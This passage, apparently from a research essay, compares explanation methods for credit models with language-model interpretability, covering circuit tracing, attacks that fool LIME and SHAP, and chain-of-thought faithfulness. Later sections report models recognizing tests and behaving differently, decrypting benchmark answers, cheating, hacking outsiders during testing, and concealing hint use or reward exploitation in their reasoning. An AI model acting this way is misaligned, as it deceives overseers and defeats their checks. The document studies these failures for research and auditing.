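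All six authors worked at Equifax, the credit bureau that sells this type of network as NeuroDecision, and the paper favours NeuroDecision in every comparison. The 95 percent figure is also less striking than it looks. The paper describes it once as a share of consumers and once as a share of reasons. If it is a share of consumers, any change of order counts as a mismatch, and two lists of the same four reasons in random order would differ 96 percent of the time. Even the consumer whose two lists had no reason in common had "30 days delinquency occurrences" on one and "number of accounts 30 days delinquent" on the other, which a lender could map to the same reason code.

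The proxy also imitated the network poorly, giving scores from 348 to 563 to consumers whom the network scored at 400. The paper says that the regression estimates the probability of default, which suggests that the researchers fitted it to borrowers' outcomes. If so, it is a separate credit model and not a true proxy. The study is therefore good evidence that a rough proxy can mislead applicants, but it does not test a close one.

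### The same scores for different reasons

A proxy can match a network's scores exactly and still use different variables. Suppose an applicant's file lists card balance, card limit and utilization, which is the balance divided by the limit. The lender's network deducts 10 points each time the balance doubles and ignores the other two variables. A proxy deducts 10 points each time the limit doubles and another 10 each time utilization doubles. Because the balance equals the limit times utilization, both models give every applicant the same score.

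One applicant owes 8,000 dollars on a limit of 40,000, and a reference applicant owes 2,000 on a limit of 10,000, so both use 20 percent of their limit. The network and the proxy both deduct 20 points from the first applicant's score, but the network does so for the higher balance and the proxy for the higher limit. A notice based on the proxy would give the limit as the reason, even though the network does not use it.

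The lender could compare scores for every real applicant and never notice this mistake. To find it, the lender would have to change the limit in the file, leave the balance alone and rescore the applicant with the network, which would give the same score as before.

This is why FinRegLab advises that proxies "should not be used for generating adverse action notices". It presents this as a settled view among practitioners, not as a new experimental finding. Equifax has a stricter rule. It requires the reasons to come from the model that produced the score, which would exclude even a proxy that gave the right reasons.

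### Circuit tracing, step by step

The method Anthropic published in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) would also break Equifax's rule, because it too takes its explanation from a second model.

The researchers begin by training transcoders, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had introduced for this kind of analysis the year before. Whereas a sparse autoencoder tries to reproduce the vector it reads, a transcoder reads the vector that enters an MLP layer and tries to predict the one that comes out, so it imitates a step of the computation. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, each learned feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

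$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the total prediction error across all layers plus a sparsity penalty. The largest versions had 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The replacement model uses the transcoders in place of the MLP layers and keeps the original model's attention layers.

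The researchers then choose one prompt and freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at the values they had when the original model processed it. The attention patterns determine how much information each token takes from the others. The normalization factors are the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to keep its size under control. Once these are fixed, the features' direct effects on one another are additive.

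Error terms then correct the transcoders' mistakes. If an MLP layer's true output in some direction is 10 and the transcoders predict 7, the error term adds the missing 3. With such a term at every layer and token, the corrected model matches the original's activations and output exactly, however good or bad the transcoders are. Even transcoders that always predicted zero would give a perfect match, because the error terms would supply the MLP layers' entire output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same correction, notes that the match holds only for the given prompt, since each prompt needs its own error terms.

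The corrected model can now be drawn as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The connection from a node $s$ to a feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between them. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 6 units from "Dallas" features, 1 from other features and 2 from error terms. Its total input is 9, and the graph cannot say where two-ninths of it came from, because error terms have no inputs to trace.

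Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program prunes the graph. It ignores the signs of the connections and rescales them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If the matrix $A$ now holds these shares, then $A^2$ holds the influence along two-step paths, $A^3$ along three-step paths, and so on. The total is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The program keeps the nodes with the most influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which together explain about 20 percent less of the behaviour than the full set. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

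Finally, the researchers test the graph by changing features in the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows one path working out the last digit and others estimating the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95. The size was still about right, but the answer ended in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

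These experiments are a weaker test than they might appear. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the experiments are almost certain to confirm one feature's direct effect on another, because they keep the attention patterns frozen and use the same fixed connections as the graph. The informative results are the indirect effects and the change in the model's answer. To change the answer, the researchers often had to push a feature well below zero because switching it off was not enough.

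### How much the replacement misses

The table gives the main measurements from Ameisen and colleagues.

| Measurement | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same most likely next token, without error terms | 18-layer model | 50 percent of prompts |
| Reconstruction error in MLP outputs | 18-layer model | 11.5 percent |
| Reconstruction error in MLP outputs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7 percent |
| Influence on the answer that starts in error terms | One example prompt, 18-layer model | 39 percent |
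| Rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of one feature on another | 20 prompts | 0.72 |

The 50 percent figure comes from prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence, which leaves out the easiest cases. The 39 percent figure is for a single prompt and counts every path back to its source. By a more lenient measure, which counts only the immediate inputs to important nodes, error terms made up 20 percent of the same graph.

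The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some failures follow from the frozen attention patterns. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature marking B as correct, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. In another case, someone asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal. A safety monitor would most want to understand unusual prompts like this one.

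Replacement models with more features matched the original's next token more often. But when the researchers made the same small change inside both models, the largest replacements responded slightly less like the original. At every size, the two models' responses were similar one layer after the change and drifted further apart with each later layer.

For another prompt, the model must name the country that goes with Copenhagen. When each layer has its own transcoder, the graph contains a path through seven successive "Copenhagen" features, along with "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features that reinforce one another. The cross-layer version collapses these into features in the first layer. Its graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unfaithful if the original model does use those steps.

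The training penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have lengths that add up to 4. Training therefore favours the single feature, whether or not the original model did the work in stages.

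### Later results

By August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations had replicated and extended the method, as Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe. Match rates can be much higher than 50 percent. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same next token as the original 98.7 percent of the time. However, the prompts covered a narrow set of memory tasks, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

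*Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides some direct evidence for transcoders. In a model whose true features were known, transcoders found directions with an average similarity of 0.71 to the true ones, compared with 0.47 for sparse autoencoders. This supports the idea that imitating a computation reveals more than reproducing its result.

Shabalin and Piotrowski are more critical in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). They trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, changing only the random seed. In transcoders with a million features, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other run. The layer has 20,480 neurons if positive and negative activations count separately. About half of the recurring features were near copies of single neurons, and in smaller transcoders most of them were. Features that did not resemble a neuron were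 almost no help in predicting how the layer would respond to a small change in its input.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement from the model's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones and adding a small learned correction. It reconstructed the layer's output less accurately than transcoders did, but came closer to the original model's next-token probabilities. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves the reconstruction without affecting what the model does. Transcoders were still better at picking out specific concepts. For 76 percent of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself. Almost no neuron did this. The study mainly covers transcoders for single layers in models of up to 27 billion parameters, with only preliminary results for the cross-layer kind that Anthropic used.

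These results raise the question of whether language-model researchers need a stand-in at all. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits directly through MLP neurons and found that the neurons were as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. Explaining the original model in terms of its own parts would satisfy Equifax's rule, although many neurons still respond to several unrelated things.

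### What the credit proxies lacked

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that an explanation read from a replacement model explains, first of all, the replacement. If two mechanisms always produce the same output, comparing outputs cannot show which one the original uses. This applies to both the card-limit proxy and the corrected replacement model, whose output matches the original's exactly because of its error terms.

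Scores that go beyond a simple match can also mislead. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) took circuits with a known mechanism, made altered versions of the same size, and scored both with a common faithfulness test, which replaces the activations outside a circuit and checks how much of the model's behaviour remains. In some cases an altered circuit scored higher than the true one, even though it reproduced substantially less of the model's behaviour on new examples.

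The stand-in models used in circuit tracing are nevertheless less likely than the credit proxies were to match the original through a different mechanism. A cross-layer transcoder has to match a long vector at every layer, whereas a credit proxy had to match only one number for each applicant, which many combinations of variables can do. The Copenhagen example shows that a different mechanism is still possible with a transcoder.

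An attribution graph also includes error terms, which show what it fails to explain. In the graph for the scrambled request, they made the failure obvious. The Equifax proxy scored some consumers more than 150 points away from the network, but those consumers could not have learned this from its list of four reasons.

The most important protection is testing on the original model. If the "Texas" features had played no part in Claude's answer, replacing them with "California" features should not have produced "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld accept this as a partly independent check, but add that the changed features still come from the transcoder. The experiment shows that changing these features has the predicted effect, which is weaker than showing that the original model's computation is divided into the same features.

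Lenders could have made a similar check. FinRegLab's current procedure, which changes the values behind a reason and rescores the applicant, would also work for a proxy's reasons. McBurnett and colleagues warned that reducing card utilization might not help the first consumer, but they did not report using the network to rescore her with lower utilization. An applicant who receives a notice cannot run this test.

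The case against proxies therefore applies to an attribution graph that nobody has tested on the original model, but not to one used as a source of hypotheses, which is how both Anthropic papers describe their graphs. However, a successful experiment supports only the connection it tested, and a graph may still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections after pruning.

### Can a short account capture so large a model?

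Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) raise a more basic objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers partly in response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They argue that no account short enough for a person to use could be true of a frontier model. The model's weights take up terabytes, about a billion times as much space as a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, a far smaller model could probably have done the same job. Rudin similarly argues that a perfectly accurate explanation could replace the model.

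Hendrycks and Hiscott add that compression discards rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also cite earlier work in the field, in which researchers at DeepMind spent months tracing one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The components the researchers found worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules. The essay describes this as an approach they have developed and used themselves, so they have a stake in it.

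One reply is that circuit tracing explains only one token on one prompt, and a short account of that could be accurate even if the full model cannot be summarized. A rejection notice likewise gives four reasons for one decision without describing the rest of the credit model. This answers the argument about file sizes, but it gives up generality. Ameisen and colleagues say that their circuit holds only locally and that the field's ultimate goal is one that holds for all inputs. A safety case would need something closer to that goal.

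In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue instead that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. For example, researchers discovered that a small network had learned to do modular addition with Fourier transforms. If Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right, researchers don't have to invent a simplification, because training has already produced one, but the explanation of a frontier model might still be long.

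The point about rare cases is easier to test. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examined circuits for a standard task in which a language model must work out which of two people received something. One circuit gave the same answer as the full model in 98.7 percent of the cases the model got right, but only 9.3 percent of those it got wrong. Building the circuit from equal numbers of correct and incorrect cases raised agreement on errors to 44 percent and lowered agreement on correct answers to 91 percent. The global surrogate in the earlier credit example similarly failed on the few people with both problems.

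Some of the lost cases could be recovered. When the researchers added 63 components to another version of the circuit, its agreement with the model's errors rose from 14 to 75 percent. But this made the explanation longer, and the researchers had to know which errors they wanted it to explain.

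## Adversarial experiments: explanations that hide what a model uses

In the experiments described so far, explanations went wrong unintentionally. But a lender that discriminates would have a reason to mislead auditors, and several researchers have tested whether it could do so with a false explanation.

### Models that answer an explainer differently

LIME and SHAP explain a model's decision about an applicant by altering the applicant's data and scoring the altered versions. Some of those versions describe people who could not exist, yet the model's predictions for them can change the explanation for the real applicant. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a company could exploit this weakness. The paper's model discriminated against real people but gave harmless answers when the data looked artificial, so the explanations mostly described the harmless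 answers.

They tried this on the COMPAS rearrest data, on crime figures for 1,994 US communities, and on German Credit, which covers 1,000 loan applicants. The discriminatory model used only one protected characteristic, so a faithful explanation would always have ranked that characteristic first. The table shows how often the explanations did not rank it first when the harmless answers depended on a single other variable.

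| Dataset | Characteristic the model used | Lost first place under LIME | Lost first place under SHAP | Real cases decided as before (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100 percent | 84 percent | 91 percent |
| Communities and Crime | Share of white residents | 100 percent | 100 percent | 75 percent |
| German Credit | Sex | 91 percent | 85 percent | 80 percent |

The version aimed at LIME decided every real case as the openly discriminatory model did. The version aimed at SHAP hid race completely in the communities data, but it decided a quarter of the real cases differently from the discriminatory model, so it lost some of the discrimination it was meant to hide. SHAP was also harder to fool when the harmless answers depended on two unrelated variables. It still ranked race first in about 30 percent of cases in the two datasets where Slack and colleagues tried this.

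A US lender could not use the German Credit version as it stands, because lenders may not score applicants by sex, and an examiner could find that variable in the list of inputs without any explanation method. The more realistic danger is a permitted variable, such as where a customer shops, that is a proxy for a protected characteristic. The same approach might hide that variable too, though the study did not test this.

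### Choosing the people in the comparison

Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, left the model alone and changed the reference group. They imagine an auditor who finds that a company's model favours one group over another. The company replies that legitimate variables explain the difference, so the auditor uses SHAP to divide it up. If $\Phi_i$ is the average attribution to variable $i$, then

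$$\sum_i \Phi_i = \text{average output for group 0} - \text{average output for group 1}$$

A large share for the protected characteristic would show that the model relies on it directly. But for privacy reasons, the auditor sees only a sample of people from each group, supplied by the company. The company draws the first sample honestly and picks the second to make the protected characteristic's share look small.

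The researchers ran 46 such attacks with samples of 200 people. None of the four datasets concerned loan defaults, though one came from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign. The attacks typically reduced the protected characteristic's attribution by about 90 percent on the bank and COMPAS data, and by about half on the census income and communities data. In one census example, gender went from having the most negative attribution to sixth place. The gap between the groups stays about the same, so the attribution removed from gender must shift to other variables. Drawing random samples repeatedly and keeping the most favorable one worked less well than the attacks.

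The auditor in this scenario also had the model's scores for everyone and checked whether the samples' scores looked typical. These checks consistently failed to expose the manipulation because the company ran them first and used only selections that would usually pass. Two people can also have the same score for different reasons, so an auditor who sees only scores cannot tell that the company has swapped one person for the other.

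### A fair-looking copy of an unfair model

A surrogate model gives a company another opportunity, because many different surrogates imitate the same model about equally well. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, searched for short lists of rules that agreed with a complex model but looked fairer. They measured unfairness as

$$\left|P(\text{favourable prediction} \mid \text{group 1}) - P(\text{favourable prediction} \mid \text{group 2})\right|$$

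On census data, the complex model predicted high incomes for men 13 percentage points more often than for women. One list of rules had a gap of only 5.8 points and still agreed with the model on 91 percent of people. On the rearrest data, the gap between racial groups was 17 points in the model and 8 in a list of rules, but that list matched only 75 percent of the model's predictions, which might have made an auditor suspicious.

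A surrogate can agree with a lender's model on most decisions and still show a much smaller gap in approval rates between groups, because changing a few decisions can be enough to shrink the gap. Suppose a lender approves 420 of 700 men (60 percent) and 120 of 300 women (40 percent). A surrogate that approves the same people, plus 30 of the women the lender refused, raises women's approval rate to 50 percent. This halves the gap, yet the surrogate still agrees with the lender's model on 97 percent of applicants.

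Those 30 women might notice that the published rules would have approved them. Aïvodji and colleagues therefore also looked for a separate explanation for each person that agreed with that person's outcome. For each of the 2,634 women they considered in the census data, they found rules that matched the decision she received and showed no unfairness among similar people.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up, included data on 29,986 Taiwanese credit-card customers. Surrogates with less than half the complex model's unfairness agreed with it on more than 90 percent of customers. However, the complex models' predictions differed between men and women by only 2 or 3 percentage points, so there was little unfairness to hide. More worryingly, surrogates built for one set of people worked about as well for others, and even for other models.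 An auditor therefore can't expose a misleading surrogate just by testing its agreement with the model on new applicants.

### Defences

A model can hide its behaviour from an explainer when the explainer's test cases look artificial, so more realistic cases should help. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) tested this by generating cases that preserve the relationships between variables. The researchers made the test harder by giving the deceptive model the same generators. With two of the three generators, LIME found the protected characteristic much more often on COMPAS and German Credit, and SHAP also improved with the best one. The defence worked less well on the communities data, which has 100 closely related variables. It may also work less well for lenders, whose models can have hundreds of overlapping measures of the same debts.

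*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey, reports that other versions of SHAP that stay close to realistic data also resisted the attack. But one such version, conditional SHAP, can give credit to a variable that the model does not use, so an auditor who relies on it to detect deception may wrongly accuse an honest lender.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, tried to detect the deception. Their auditor collects real cases independently and checks whether the model's treatment of the explainer's artificial cases differs unusually from its treatment of the real ones. With the right alarm threshold, the method caught every attack on the same three datasets without a false alarm. Any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 worked for SHAP, but LIME required one between 0.11 and 0.12. The researchers could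 find these ranges because they knew which models were deceptive, which a real auditor would not know. They also found that discarding the least plausible artificial cases brought the hidden characteristic back into the explanations.

Slack and colleagues assume that regulators can only submit cases and read the answers. Someone who can inspect the model itself could look for the part that separates real cases from artificial ones. This protection follows from the design of the attack, but the study did not test it. Inspecting the model would not stop the manipulation that Laberge and colleagues describe, which uses a genuine model and a correct SHAP calculation. They even used the tree-based version of SHAP on two of their datasets. The remedy for this manipulation is for the auditor to draw the reference group, or at least to see the full data from which the company drew it.

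The simplest check on a surrogate is to ignore it and compare approval rates in the model's actual decisions. An auditor can also find the range of unfairness among all surrogates that imitate the model well, as Aïvodji and colleagues propose. If the range is wide, a single fair-looking surrogate is weak evidence that the model is fair.

### No lender named

None of these studies identifies a lender that has manipulated its explanations. The researchers used invented companies to test what is possible and did not look for misconduct, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence about whether lenders do this. *Explanation Quality, Counterfactual Alternatives, and Prototypes*, a textbook chapter on credit scoring, still lists Slack and colleagues' result among the failures that a model validator must know about.

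A dishonest lender might not need any of these techniques, because explanation methods often disagree and it could choose the most convenient explanation. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group. The bank tells a rejected applicant that twice the income would have secured the loan, although belonging to the favoured group would also have done so. US rules make a milder version of this easy because they permit more than one reference group. An examiner could limit this kind of choice by asking the lender to commit to a method and reference group before it sees any results.

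### Frontier models that recognize a test

In all these scenarios, the institution is the suspected deceiver. A scorecard has no goals, so only a person can make its explanation deceptive. The word "dieselgate" in the sampling study's title refers to Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to recognize emissions tests and pollute less during them. A frontier model may come to recognize tests without being programmed to. If it then behaves differently during them, it resembles the system Slack and colleagues built, and it could mislead even an honest developer.

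Models can often distinguish test transcripts from real ones when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from safety and capability tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Part of the signal came from the writing style of the model in the transcript, and the researchers only partly corrected for this. The benchmark measures whether a model can recognize a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted.

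Developers and outside evaluators have also seen models recognize tests without being prompted. Li and colleagues cite two reports from 2025. The evaluator Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) described cases in which the model recognized a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had nearly caught up with US ones, after showing almost no such awareness until a few months earlier.

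The evidence on how recognition affects behaviour is more mixed. Some of it is consistent with models behaving better when watched. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* cites a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo in which a model's reasoning about being tested reduced its covert actions. In November 2026, the blogger peralice tested two Claude models in a setting that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the setting was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent of runs, but cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only fell from 57 to 53 percent. The blogger calls the findings very tentative. Both conditions were also tests, so the figures don't show how often either model would cheat in real use.

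Other results point the opposite way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) work at OpenAI, so in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* they could compare safety tests with similar situations in real use, which outside researchers cannot do. All six models they studied did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Performance did change when the model was told what the test measured, in one direction if the stated purpose was right and in the other if it was wrong. Gravity7 describes a similar finding from Google DeepMind, whose Gemini model took more unethical actions when it treated a scenario as a puzzle or a hacking game.

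An auditor who suspects a lender of hiding discrimination knows that the true picture is worse than the explanation suggests. Unlike the explanations in the credit experiments, a frontier model's test results could make the model look either better or worse than it is. During UK government safety testing in 2026, models took 19 actions to try to hack outsiders. In August the testers were still unsure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

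Testers can try to make their scenarios harder to recognize as tests, much as an auditor can ask more realistic questions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test transcripts that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use.

Developers can also look for test recognition inside the model. In 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how that awareness changed the choices. Internal measurements can also mislead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes ways to change a gradient-based explanation of a neural network substantially while keeping the network's prediction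 nearly the same.

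## Explanations written by a language model

Unlike a scorecard, a language model can write a fluent account of why it gave an answer. It can also write one about another model's decision, and researchers have proposed that lenders use language models to turn SHAP values into sentences that a loan officer or applicant can follow. Readers may find such an account convincing whether or not it is true.

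### Explaining a credit model's decision

*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of this idea, using a logistic regression and an XGBoost model trained on 39,239 loans from the online lender LendingClub. For each of 500 borrowers, it ranked the 24 input variables by their contribution to the prediction, using SHAP for XGBoost and the coefficients for the regression. The language models were GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind the frontier by the end of 2026.

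In the first version, the language model received the ranking and had to return it. The 3,000 answers contained one mistake: Claude changed delinquencies in the past "2 Years" to "2 Months". Geng and colleagues call this task translation, but their prompt told the models to copy the names in the order shown, and the models wrote no sentences. Explaining SHAP values in prose also requires accurate copying, but is much harder.

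In the second version, the language model saw the borrower's file and predicted probability of default but not the ranking, and had to name the four most important variables. Geng and colleagues measured agreement as

$$\text{Overlap@}K = \frac{|\hat{T} \cap T|}{K}$$

where $T$ contains the credit model's top $K$ variables and $\hat{T}$ the language model's. Picking four of the 24 variables at random gives an average overlap of 4/24, or 0.17.

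| Credit model | Language model | Overlap@4, no examples | Overlap@4, two worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | GPT-4-turbo | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Logistic regression | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| XGBoost | GPT-4-turbo | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| XGBoost | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| XGBoost | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 | 0.20 |

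Without worked examples, Claude named none of the logistic regression's top four variables for 76 percent of borrowers. Random lists would have missed all four for 46 percent. This suggests that Claude consistently picked other variables, and Geng and colleagues think the language models relied on general knowledge about credit. Worked examples helped GPT-4-turbo and Claude more with the regression, which applies the same coefficients to every borrower, than with XGBoost.

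The researchers also asked for a ranking of all 24 variables, which Gemini never completed. They compared the order of the variables that appeared in both top lists using Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The highest average was 0.40, which corresponds to about 70 percent of pairs in the same order.

Perfect agreement would be too strict a standard, since even two SHAP tools in the Blattner and Spiess study shared fewer than half of their four drivers. But a more capable language model could not fully solve the problem, because the prompt does not show how the credit model reached its decision. In the earlier example, two models gave every real applicant the same probability, though one used only delinquency and the other only utilization. Nobody could tell from an applicant's file and probability which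 model had made the decision.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, examined the step that the copying test left out. They built a credit model from a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications and averaged SHAP and LIME scores for each applicant. They then gave the four largest drivers, along with the applicant's file, to Phi-2, a Microsoft language model with only 2.7 billion parameters, and told it to describe in two or three sentences how these factors changed the risk. They checked the text in three ways:

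- Membership: every factor in the text is among the drivers supplied.
- Direction: the text says that a factor raises risk only if its score does.
- Coverage: the text mentions the largest driver.

In the published case, a 34-year-old renter with an income of $92,000 wanted to borrow $92,000 for a venture. The credit model predicted a 94 percent probability of default. Phi-2's explanation failed all three checks. Phi-2 attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and venture, although all three had scores that lowered the risk, and age was not among the four drivers. It omitted the loan size, whose score was nearly three times the next largest.

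Pratama and Tseng suggest that Phi-2's beliefs about credit overrode the scores. This could explain why Phi-2 treated the venture as a cause of risk, but not why it treated the high income as one, because a high income normally counts in an applicant's favour, as it did here. Phi-2 may instead have treated everything it mentioned about a high-risk applicant as a cause of the risk.

This is one documented failure of a very small model, and Pratama and Tseng say that it is not an error rate. Neither study shows how often a frontier model would misreport SHAP values in prose. A lender could still run the three checks automatically on any model's text and use a fixed template instead if the text fails any of them. But the checks compare the text only with the attributions, so a text that repeats a misleading attribution would pass.

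### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers often test whether this text is faithful with a hint experiment:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
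3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the option in the hint.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of cases from step 3 that pass step 4. A hint experiment can reveal a reason that the explanation left out. FinRegLab's test for lenders works in the opposite direction, starting with a stated reason and checking whether changing it affects the score, so it can reveal a false reason.

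The best-known results come from Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit such hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

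Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 percent of them. The rate ranged from 40 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. Models acknowledged a supposed leak of the answer key 79 percent of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation only 36 percent of the time.

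DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 percent in this experiment, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. That is poor evidence of improvement, because Young's hints were more explicit and his judge may have been more lenient. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) found that the rate varied with the judge. On the same 10,276 cases, it was 74 percent with a keyword search, 83 percent with a keyword search backed by a panel of language models, and 70 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while the keyword search only checked whether the reasoning mentioned it.

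Step 3 can also introduce an error. A model may change its answer on a second run by chance, and if the new answer matches the hint, the test counts the model's explanation as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint.

A user who reads only the final answer learns much less. By a rough keyword count, Young found an acknowledgment in about 87 percent of the reasoning texts but only 29 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show only a summary of their newest models' reasoning, so outside researchers cannot run the same test on the full text.

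AI agents also receive information through software tools that fetch emails, documents and records. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters, using cues that revealed a user's preferences. In a scenario about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, for instance, the cue showed whether the user was liberal or conservative. Each cue was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and the model received it either in the user's message or from a tool.

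The researchers measured how often the answer followed the preference (the cue-following rate, CFR) and, in those cases, how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer (the verbalized commitment rate, VCR). The share of all answers that followed the preference without admitting it is

$$\text{UAR} = \text{CFR}\,(1 - \text{VCR})$$

If half the answers follow the preference and 40 percent of those disclose it in their reasoning, the share of all answers that follow it without disclosing it is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent.

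When the cue came from a tool, all 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, were less likely to disclose that they had tailored their answers. The same was true when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The share of tailored answers without this disclosure was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tools than for user messages. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap in seven of them, but in four of those seven it mainly reduced disclosure in their reasoning about user messages.

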